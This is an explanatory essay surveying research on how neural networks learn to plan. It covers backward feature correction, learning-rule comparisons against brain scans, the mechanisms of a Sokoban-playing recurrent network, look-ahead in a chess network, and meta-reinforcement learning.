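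They found the same pattern in a fully connected network and a small residual network, on digits and on small colour photographs. They tested only two categories and at most a few dozen examples, and they do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with plenty of data. At this scale, the architecture explains how a random network can be right more than 80% of the time, and SGD explains much of the remaining improvement. Neither study compared backpropagation with another credit assignment method, so the two studies show how much following the gradient can matter, but not whether an approximate gradient would do as well.

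### How later layers correct earlier ones

The random-sampling experiments treat a network as a single function. A different line of theory concerns how the layers come to work together. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, prove that a deep network can efficiently learn certain complicated functions if all its layers train at once. Their example is a function of many inputs that depends on only three of them:

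x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

A good network would compute x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ in its lower layers, and its higher layers would reuse the result to build the squared term. But if the lower layers train alone, they fit the whole function as closely as they can with a polynomial of degree 4. The squared term contains 0.1x₃⁴ and a product of x₁⁴ and x₃². The lower layers can capture some of this by learning (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which mixes x₃ into a feature that should involve only x₁. Layers added later would then build on that faulty feature.

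When all the layers train together, the upper ones gradually learn the squared term. This removes it from the remaining error, so the lower layers no longer benefit from using x₃ and their feature returns to x₁⁴. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. They also observed something like it in AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers. When they trained the first layer alone, its features had stopped improving by epoch 80, but they improved again once the other layers began to train too.

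The theorem depends on restrictive assumptions. Each neuron squares its input, so the network computes a polynomial whose degree doubles with each layer. Some connections must skip layers, and the inputs must follow a distribution such as a Gaussian. The function to be learned must be a network of the same type, with layers that narrow in a prescribed way. The depth must grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of input variables. For a million input variables and logarithms in base 2, log log d is about 4.

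Allen-Zhu and Li also require an "information gap", in which each layer contributes much less to the answer than the layer below it. They find some support for this in image recognition. A network with two hidden layers classifies over 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and going from seven layers to eight raises accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that joint training succeeds on these functions and that several other methods, including networks with a single hidden layer and models that combine fixed features, need vastly more data or computation. They believe layer-by-layer training would fail as well, but they support this with the example above and an intuitive argument instead of a proof.

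The idea matters for any algorithm that spans many layers. In a search circuit, early layers might represent candidate moves and later layers might evaluate them. Which details of a move are worth representing depends on how the later layers evaluate it, so the early layers can't learn good features without information about the later ones. A rule that trains each layer on its own goal wouldn't provide that information. Backpropagation does, and feedback alignment and predictive coding might too, since they also send errors down through the network. The theorem can't be used to rank these three rules.

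The information gap may be the assumption that fits search least well. It lets a network learn a crude answer first and refine it layer by layer. A planner might develop this way if it first learned to make good guesses and then improved on them by comparing plans. But a mechanism that proposes moves and one that evaluates them are of little use without each other. If neither improves the answer until both work, joint training has no crude version to refine.

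### Four learning rules against brain scans

Comparing networks with the brain has seemed to offer another way to weigh architecture against learning. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained the same small convolutional network with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Under the last rule, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to which of its two neurons fired first. A fifth network kept its random starting weights. Training used 8,000 CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels and five random starts per rule. For predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity, backpropagation still trained the final layers.

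The brain data came from three people who lay in a scanner and looked at 720 pictures of objects. For each pair of pictures, Leutenegger calculated how much the network's two responses differed and how much the brain's did. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of differences, so 1 would mean that brain and network order the pairs identically. V1 and V2 are the first two visual areas of the cortex, LOC responds to objects, and IT is the highest area in the comparison.

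| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | V1 | V2 | LOC | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | 0.029 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
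| One person's scans against the other two's | | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

The untrained network matched V1 and V2 better than any trained one, and the network trained with feedback alignment matched V1 worst. No two networks differed significantly in how well they matched IT. Leutenegger first concluded that architecture affects the match to early visual areas more than the learning rule does.

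Two follow-up studies by the same researcher undermined that conclusion. The networks were trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels but tested on pictures of 224 by 224. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), Leutenegger found that the untrained network's lead over backpropagation at V1 was 0.030 at the larger size and vanished at the smaller one. Each picture's average brightness alone scored 0.054 at V1, as high as the untrained network.

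Then, in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), Leutenegger traced the lead to the way he had prepared the data. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and some voxels respond more strongly than others whatever the picture. Suppose two pictures produce the responses (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) in three voxels. Their correlation is −1. Adding a constant pattern of (10, 0, −10) to both gives (11, −1, −10) and (9, 1, −10), which have a correlation of 0.985. The remaining differences between pictures depend largely on how strongly each picture drives the shared pattern. The untrained network's responses had more of this structure, which made them look more like the brain's.

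Subtracting the shared pattern cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then predicted that leaving the pattern in would also make the untrained network look better in the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has scans of eight people. It did so in all eight, by 0.116 on average. When the data were prepared in the dataset's standard way, the untrained network was behind in all eight. This is the most convincing part of the work because Leutenegger made the prediction before seeing the results. Of the study's 88 predictions, 24 failed, and Leutenegger lists them all.

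A different method fits a formula to predict each voxel's response from a network's features. With this method, the network trained with backpropagation predicted responses better than the untrained network in both datasets. In the first dataset, it also predicted them better than the networks trained with the other three learning rules. But a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 responses better than any of the networks.

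Backpropagation still led the untrained network in LOC after the reanalysis. The finding that feedback alignment is worst at V1 is less certain, because it depends on the original preparation of the data and Leutenegger did not repeat the full ranking. The feedback alignment network was also much worse than the other trained networks at recognizing images, so its low score may reflect poor training in general.

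As with the monkey recordings, even a robust match could not identify the brain's learning rule, because different rules can produce similar features. Leutenegger cites 1996 work by Olshausen and Field, who trained a model to describe natural images with few active units and obtained responses like those of V1 neurons. The training used no labels and no errors from a later task. The match also depends on architecture, training images and the inborn wiring of the cortex, which no learning rule explains. If the untrained network's lead had been real, it would have shown that convolutional wiring can produce V1-like responses, but it would not have shown that synapses in V1 don't learn.

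### When architecture could settle whether a network searches

If networks that search were common among all the networks that fit the training data, architecture could determine whether a network learns to search. Random sampling could then find networks that search without any learning rule, and most learning rules would probably find them too. At the opposite extreme, no choice of weights lets a single neuron compute whether its two inputs match, so no learning rule can teach it to.

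Chiang and colleagues, and Peleg and Hein, sampled networks that classify images. Doing the same for planning would be difficult. If each position in a game offers four moves, one of them correct, the chance of randomly choosing the correct move in all of 16 positions is 1 in 4.3 billion. A table of 16 moves would fit such data just as well as a planner, so the experiment would need many more positions, which would make sampling hopeless. Researchers would also have to look inside the networks they found to tell whether they plan or use a table.

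Training could also produce planners that are rare in the sample, since SGD reached networks that random sampling seldom did. In that case the learning rule would matter. Even if planners were common, a strongly biased learning rule might not produce them, just as sign-only descent did not produce the angle procedure in the addition experiments.

The optimizers that try changes and keep the helpful ones offer a more practical test, since they have handled 1,000 examples. Researchers could use one to train a small planning network, train a copy with backpropagation, and look for a search circuit in both. If both networks had the circuit, that would suggest that the architecture and the task produce search. If the two had learned the task equally well but only the copy trained with backpropagation had the circuit, that would suggest that the gradient matters.

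## A Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan

Researchers have traced how one small network plans its moves in the puzzle Sokoban, and they can identify which of its weights extend a plan and which help to reject one. In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is usually lost. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving every level.

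### Training without a planner

Designers of programs for such games usually build in a planner, such as a procedure that simulates moves and explores a tree of outcomes. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planner.

The network's memory has the same layout as the board. In each of three layers, every square has 32 numbers, one for each "channel". A layer updates a square's numbers from those of the square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The three layers run in order three times before each move, for nine stages of computation. The memory carries over to the next move. A small final network turns the memory into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

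The training was model-free, meaning the network was not given a simulator of the game and did not have to learn one as a separate task. It got 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a little for each step. If a move led to more reward than the network had estimated, training used gradients from backpropagation to make that move more likely. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the training with updates that each covered 20 moves, so an error could travel back through at most 60 passes of the three layers.

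Guez and colleagues compared several architectures on levels that were not used in training. Each level had four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid.

| Architecture | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with a board-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| Large residual network, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Network with a built-in simulator (I2A) | 21% | 84% |
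| Recurrent network without the board layout | 5% | 74% |
| Network with a built-in search tree (ATreeC) | 1% | 57% |
| Network that imitates a planning algorithm (VIN) | 12% | 56% |

The winning network's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with up to seven boxes. When Guez and colleagues trained it on just 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one pass per move, the gap was 33.5 points.

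These results rule out the possibility that the network simply memorized boards, but a network could get the same scores with good rules of thumb. Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour alone, so researchers learned what happens inside the network only from later work.

### Reading and rewriting the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own copy of the network and searched its memory for plans. Based on what happened later in the game, they labeled each square with the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers with only 160 weights, to predict each label from the memory at that square.

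The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board, so the network had already computed where things would go. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

A network might hold such information without using it. To test whether this network used it, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take.

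| Layer edited | Player's route changed | Same with random patterns | Box's route changed | Same with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network acts on the plan, although the researchers had designed simple levels for the test. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024 on the most difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 moves ahead. Editing the memory changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases on average. The figure was 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three other directions and excluded pushes that would obviously ruin the level. When they stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it.

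*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then showed that the probes were unnecessary. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, a strong value at a square directly indicates that a box or the player will move from there, usually in one particular direction. Erasing the stored contents of these path channels cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to erasing more channels.

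Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves further ahead. This lets the network plan to push one box right across a square and later push a second box down across the same square. The plan for the second push stays in a long-term channel until the first push is over, and then moves to a short-term one.

### From first arrow to abandoned route

Because individual channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues could read much of the planning procedure from the weights between them:

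1. **Start.** Weights that respond to boxes and targets in the image switch on path channels next to them. Routes start at both ends, forward from each box and backward from each target.
2. **Extend.** Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy a route's activity to the next square in the same direction. Weaker ones let the route turn a corner, so it mostly turns only when it can't go straight on.
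3. **Check.** Walls produce negative values in the path channels, which stop a route from passing through them.
4. **Abandon.** The same extension kernels carry a negative value back along a blocked route and weaken it square by square.
5. **Choose.** Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until one remains.
6. **Act.** The route for the box determines a route for the player, and a few channels pick out the next move. After the move, the new image cancels the part of the plan that the player has just carried out.

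One 20 by 20 level shows the fourth step. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the weights for straight movement are stronger. It met a wall, turned right and met another wall. The negative value there spread back along the route until a different turn at the junction became stronger, and the path from that turn joined the route growing from the box. When the researchers forced the value at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, similar interventions prevented the weakening in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones.

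The fifth step can turn a small advantage into a clear win. After training, a direction's channels strengthen themselves with an average weight of about 0.5 and suppress the other directions with a weight of about 0.2. Suppose "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9. After one round, "down" is 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.32 and "right" is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.25. After three rounds, "down" is five times as strong as "right". (The real network also receives other inputs, which keep the winning route from fading.)

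Taufeeque and colleagues tested this mechanism on a level with two equally good routes. Normally only one route stays active after a couple of moves, but both stayed active when they removed the weights between the two directions. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random weights, and most of those networks showed the same suppression between directions. The suppression had formed after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

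### What extra time adds

If the network builds its plan gradually, it should benefit from more time before its first move. When Guez and colleagues forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A small one-layer recurrent network without the board layout, which made one pass per move, did not improve with the extra steps.

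Taufeeque and colleagues broke down the effect of six idle steps.

| Result on medium-difficulty levels | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with the idle steps | 6.9% |
| Solved only without them | 2.2% |
| Solved both ways, higher score with them | 19.0% |
| Solved both ways, same score | 50.2% |
| Solved both ways, lower score with them | 5.3% |
| Solved neither way | 16.5% |

Overall success rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. The network solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the network tended to place its first box in these levels about four moves too early, which often blocked the rest of the solution. The plans that the probe read out also became longer and more accurate during the idle steps.

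The network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five moves of a level, although each step reduced its score. Forcing it to stand still for six steps removed about three-quarters of these early circles. Its plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and then improved faster than at comparable moments in other levels. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained versions that lost fewer points for standing still than for walking. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often these versions stood still instead of circling, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same. These results are good evidence that the circles are mostly a learned way to gain computing time, although some may be accidents.

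### Does it compare alternatives?

The two studies led by Taufeeque seem to disagree about whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't do this. They could not find a value for each plan in the network's memory, and the number of idle steps a level required was only weakly related to how much work A*, a standard search program, did on the same level.

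The 2025 study found that the network's memory holds competing routes at the same time and that a mechanism chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues now describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and say it has a learned value function.

The newer evidence is better because it comes from the weights, whereas the older evidence was a failed attempt to find something. The network meets the definition of a search circuit because it represents candidate routes, tests them against walls and targets, and selects among them. But it has a "value function" only in a loose sense, since longer routes do not have lower activity in the path channels even though every step lowers the score. The network usually picks the shortest route because routes grow at about the same speed, so the shortest one connects first.

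Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by placing two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but it chose the shorter route when the longer one was three squares short and the shorter one was still two short.

The comparison also seems to cover routes for single boxes more than whole solutions. In one level, the network kept swapping two boxes on and off the same target, although a second target was available. Taufeeque and colleagues say such failures are rare, but they cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes.

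### Can it be given a new goal?

In a limited sense, the network gets a new goal in every level, because the targets are in different places and it builds its routes outward from them. It also passes an informal version of the closed-street test for route planners. Bush and colleagues show examples in which walls appear or disappear during a level and the network changes its plan. They also show it planning on boards with extra boxes and targets, and on a board without a player.

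These examples don't test retargetability, because they change the network's input image and not its internal representation of the goal. The route interventions don't test it either, because they changed the plan and not the goal. A direct test would erase a target from the channels that mark targets, write it in elsewhere and check whether new routes grow from there. This may not be enough, because every layer also receives the encoded image on every pass, so the old target would keep starting routes.

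Switching the network to a different kind of goal would be harder still. The weights that start a route respond to boxes and targets, and the extension kernels connect the two with box moves. No known part of this mechanism could be changed on its own to make the network keep boxes away from the targets or trap one in a corner. The network therefore looks like a planner for one kind of goal with adjustable destinations, which is far from general search.

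### Trouble on larger boards

The planning part of the network can run on a board of any size because each layer applies the same weights at every square. The final network works only on a fixed board size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple readout and tested the modified network on levels that people had designed for human players. It solved 64 of the 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. The largest solved levels had three to four times the area of the training boards.

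The network still failed on some simple levels. In a zig-zag level, where the player must push boxes up and down a series of long lanes, it succeeded on boards of up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one, however long it waited before moving. A route planner with a correct map would have solved the larger boards too, but would have taken longer.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan's activity fades as it spreads, and that the original network cannot extend a route beyond about 10 to 15 squares. If, for illustration, each new square got 0.9 times the activity of the last, 21% would be left after 15 squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 would turn 0.9 into 1.08, so the activity would grow as it spread.

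Multiplying those weights by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25. Larger factors made it unreliable. On a 40 by 40 level, a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, while activity elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and at random. This would be expected if bad routes now grew too strong for the network to abandon.

The procedure is therefore general in form, but its weights are tuned to the distances in the training levels. Training did not extend its reach beyond those distances, which is hardly surprising, since a longer reach would have earned no extra reward on small boards.

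### Look-ahead in a chess network

Evidence also comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that was not built for research on planning. It combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. Even so, it is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

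The experiment used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each solution had a winning first move, a reply by the opponent and a follow-up third move. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the third move before choosing the first.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed one detail of a position, such as adding a piece, and copied the resulting activity for a single square into the network's processing of the original position. They looked for squares where the swap most reduced the probability of the correct first move. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land stood out. At layer 10, the swap there reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the most damaging swap at any other square reduced the log odds by 0.55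 on average.

They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. It is one of about 1.5 million attention entries, which determine how much each square draws on each other square. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe read out the third move with 92% accuracy.

This is convincing evidence of look-ahead in these positions, but weaker evidence of search, because all three results concern the best line of play and not the alternatives that a search would reject. Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles where look-ahead was most likely, and they don't claim that the network uses it in every position. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, and the results were weaker when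 the two squares differed.

### One learning rule and several outcomes

All the networks in the table of Sokoban architectures learned from the same kind of signal, but they differed widely in what they learned. The recurrent network without the board layout solved far fewer levels than the best network, even though both had three layers and three passes, and the learning rule can't explain that difference.

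The residual network has no memory between moves, so it plans from scratch at each one, mostly in its early and middle layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a probe could read future box pushes from it almost as well as from the recurrent network. It can't use extra time to improve its plan, and it solved 59% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77% for the recurrent network. Researchers haven't analysed its weights in the same detail, so it may choose among routes differently or not compare them at all.

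The winning architecture suits Sokoban particularly well because a box moves one square at a time in one of four directions, and each layer passes information one square at a time. A useful model of the game's moves can therefore be just a few weights that copy activity to the neighbouring square. This made the planner easy for training to find, although Guez and colleagues describe their design as having no special structure for planning, which is true compared with its rivals. A similar point may apply to chess, where Jenner and colleagues found attention heads (separate units of attention in each layer) whose patterns match the moves of a knight, bishop or rook.

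Performance also depends on the training data. Networks that Guez and colleagues trained on only 1,000 Sokoban levels did worse, even on those same levels, than networks trained on more levels, probably because the smaller set had too few easy levels for them to start learning. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

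### An experiment that would isolate the learning rule

None of these studies changed the credit assignment method, so they show that backpropagation can produce a planner but not whether another method would have produced the same one, a different one or none. The Sokoban network is well suited to testing this because it has only 1.29 million weights and researchers know what to look for.

The experiment would keep the architecture, levels, rewards, optimizer and starting weights the same, and change only how errors reach the weights.

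| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation with errors cut off after each move | Whether credit must travel between moves |
| Random e-prop | Whether indirect effects between neurons must receive credit |
| Learned feedback weights | Whether weight transport matters |
| Equilibrium propagation with a weak pull | Whether a local estimate of the gradient is enough |
| Evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights | Whether the gradient is needed at all |

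Fixed random feedback would be a poor choice because it does badly in convolutional networks even on images. Symmetric e-prop would fail because a layer of 256 units separates the recurrent layers from the output.

The first version might work better than the argument about ten steps of thinking suggests. In that example, a separate weight proposed the first candidate and needed credit from the final step. The Sokoban network uses the same extension kernels on every pass. If those kernels learned to extend a route within the nine stages before one move, they would keep extending it over later moves without error having to travel back across those moves.

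Researchers would have to tune each version separately and compare networks that solve about the same share of levels. If a network never learned Sokoban, that would show that its learning rule works poorly, but not which algorithm the rule tends to produce. Smaller boards with two boxes might let networks trained with weaker rules learn well enough to be compared.

Taufeeque and colleagues developed an automatic way to label path channels, but it relies on single channels holding the plan. In the addition experiments, changing the size of each neuron's learning signal spread the same algorithm over nearly the whole layer. If a learning rule did this in Sokoban, a search of single channels could miss a working planner, so researchers would also need probes, the route interventions and the test with idle steps.

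## Slow reward learning that produces a faster learner inside

Training changed the Sokoban network's weights slowly, but the trained network builds a new plan for each level using only its activity. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the brain works similarly, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex until its activity carries out a learning procedure of its own. The process that changes the synapses is the outer learner, and the procedure carried out by the activity is the inner learner.

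On the standard account, the dopamine signal that changes synapses is a reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. But recordings show that prefrontal neurons encode recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option, which is most of what a reward-learning system needs. The brain therefore seems to have two such systems, and Wang and colleagues argue that the dopamine system produces the prefrontal one. Their proposal requires a recurrent network that receives its own last action and reward as inputs, a slow reward-driven rule that adjusts its weights, and a series of related tasks.

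### Learning with frozen weights

Their simplest demonstration uses a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. Each episode gave the network 100 trials on a new pair of machines. The network had 48 LSTM units, which are recurrent units with a protected memory. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes. It still tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one. Since the weights could not change, anything the network learned about the new machines had to be stored in its activity.

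For example, suppose a single neuron chooses between the two arms, and their success probabilities always add up to 1. A failure on the left is then as good a sign for the right arm as a success on the right. After each trial, the neuron's activity m becomes 0.7m + 0.3s, where s is +1 if the outcome favoured the left arm and −1 if it favoured the right. The neuron chooses left whenever m is zero or more.

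| Trial | Choice | Outcome | s | m after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Reward | +1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Left | Reward | +1 | 0.51 |
| 3 | Left | Nothing | −1 | 0.06 |
| 4 | Left | Nothing | −1 | −0.26 |
| 5 | Right | Reward | −1 | −0.48 |

The weights 0.7 and 0.3 never change, but after two failures the neuron switches to the right arm. The update equals m + 0.3(s − m), a standard learning rule with a learning rate of 0.3. The outer learner has to find weights that make the activity update this way.

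In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier account of the bandit experiments, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues compared the network with algorithms designed for the problem. The network lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms, but more than Gittins indices, which are optimal here. This result averages the best five of 100 training settings, so it shows what this kind of training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves. When the researchers removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

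The inner learner also adapts to the kind of task it trained on. Networks trained on arms whose payoff probabilities added up to 1 found the better arm sooner on such arms than networks trained on unrelated arms, but did worse when the arms were unrelated. In another simulation, the payoff probabilities were stable for a while and then switched often. With its weights frozen, the network learned faster in the unstable periods, as people do. Its learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used in training, but the two rates are hard to compare because they multiply different quantities. The change in learning speed between stable and unstable periods is better evidence of a separate learner.

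One task from 2016 looks even more like planning. Of eleven arms, nine paid 1, one paid 5, and the last paid at most 1, but the amount showed which arm paid 5. A payout of 0.2, for example, meant arm 2. Episodes lasted five trials. The trained network pulled the informative arm first and then the best arm four times, which earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average. Trying the other arms in turn and staying with the one that paid 5 would earn 11 on average. However, arm 11 was the informative arm in every episode, so the network could have learned to start with it as a habit.

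### Behaviour that looks like planning

The two-step task is meant to separate planning from habit. In the 2018 version, the player chooses action A1 or A2. A1 leads to state S1 80% of the time and to S2 otherwise, while A2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these reward probabilities have a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial.

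Suppose a player chooses A1, lands in S2 by an uncommon transition and gets a reward. Model-free learning, which only strengthens rewarded actions, makes A1 more likely next time. A planner switches to A2, because S2 is probably the better state and A2 usually leads there. If both states were equally likely to be better beforehand, the reward raises the probability that S2 is better to 0.9, or 0.88 after allowing for a swap. The planner then expects a reward with probability 0.80 in S2 and 0.20 in S1, so A2 is worth 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68, compared with 0.32 for A1.

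Wang and colleagues trained networks for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials with a model-free rule, then froze the weights. With the weights frozen, the networks repeated or switched their choices as a planner would, and as rats do on the same task. In the network they examined, the reward prediction errors closely matched those of a planning algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to the part of the model-free errors that the planning algorithm did not share.

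However, simpler strategies can produce this behaviour. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several players on the original two-step task and on a reduced version similar to Wang and colleagues' task. Planning gave no advantage on the original task, where the planner won 55.7% of trials and the model-free player won 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning did not improve performance there. In the reduced version, the planner won 64.9% of trials and the model-free player won 59.4%. But the changes that made planning useful also made shortcuts more rewarding.

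| Strategy | What it keeps between trials | Looks like planning from the last trial? | Looks like planning over several trials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A value for each first action | Yes, until the analysis is corrected | No |
| Reward as cue | Where the last trial ended and whether it paid | Yes | No |
| Latent state | The probability that each state is the better one | Yes | Yes |
| Planner | A value for each state, plus the transition probabilities | Yes | Yes |

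The model-free player passes the simplest test by accident, because when it already favours the better action, it is more likely both to get a common, rewarded transition and to repeat the action anyway. Adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices removes this effect.

The latent-state player is harder to rule out. It infers which state is probably more rewarding and then follows a fixed habit, such as "if S2 is better, choose A2". It never calculates where an action will lead, but it got about as much reward as the planner. It also passes the multi-trial analysis that Wang and colleagues used to exclude a model-free alternative. The matching prediction errors don't rule it out either, because the planning algorithm they used for comparison also tracks which state is better, and any player that tracks this would predict similar rewards.

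Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that their results had other interpretations. Behaviour alone may still help to tell these apart, because Akam and colleagues could distinguish simulated planners from simulated agents with a latent-state strategy by fitting both models to the choices. Changing the transitions could also help. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version of the task in which a cue announces that the transitions have reversed. Even then, an agent could respond correctly without planning by storing four habits, one for each combination of cue and better state. A stronger test would train a network on many sets of transition probabilities and test it on new ones.

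### An inner learner is not a search circuit

An inner learner changes its behaviour as it gains experience, while a search circuit compares possible actions by how well they would serve a goal. A network can have one without the other. The Sokoban network plans routes on boards it has never seen, but the game's rules never change, so it doesn't need to learn them as it plays.

The bandit network shows the opposite case. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, point out that an optimal player only has to remember how many times each arm has succeeded and failed. In a 20-trial episode, there are at most 210 such records for an arm before the last choice. If a Gittins index for each record is calculated in advance and stored in a table, the player can look up each arm's index and choose the arm with the higher one. The player compares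 two actions this way without working out what might happen next, so this is at most a very limited kind of search.

Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks until the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal players. They then trained a small translator network to turn an optimal player's record into the trained network's activity, and another to do the reverse. The translated states led to similar outputs, which suggests that the networks tracked much the same information as the optimal players. The match in activity is weaker evidence, because untrained networks often matched at least as well. The researchers suspect that even random recurrent connections preserve a lot of the history.

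What a network stores also depends on its training objective. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports that adding self-supervised prediction modules brought the network's activity closer to the record an optimal player would keep in a two-armed bandit task.

An inner learner can also be redirected without any search, by changing only an input, as moving a target does in Sokoban. Wang and colleagues built a network that received the reward prediction error as an input, and used it to simulate an experiment in which rats chose between a lever with a small, certain reward and one with a larger, risky reward. Blocking dopamine when a lever delivered a reward made the rats choose that lever less. Lowering the network's error input had the same effect, even though its weights were frozen. Wang and colleagues suggest that dopamine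 may therefore carry information about rewards to the inner learner as well as train synapses.

### Blocking plasticity in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested the division of labour in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Mice licked a left or right spout for water. On each trial, one spout had a higher chance of receiving a new drop (60% against 10%, or 52.5% against 17.5%), and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. Within a session, the mice learned which side was better. Over many sessions, they got better at learning this, as they came to follow recent rewards more closely.

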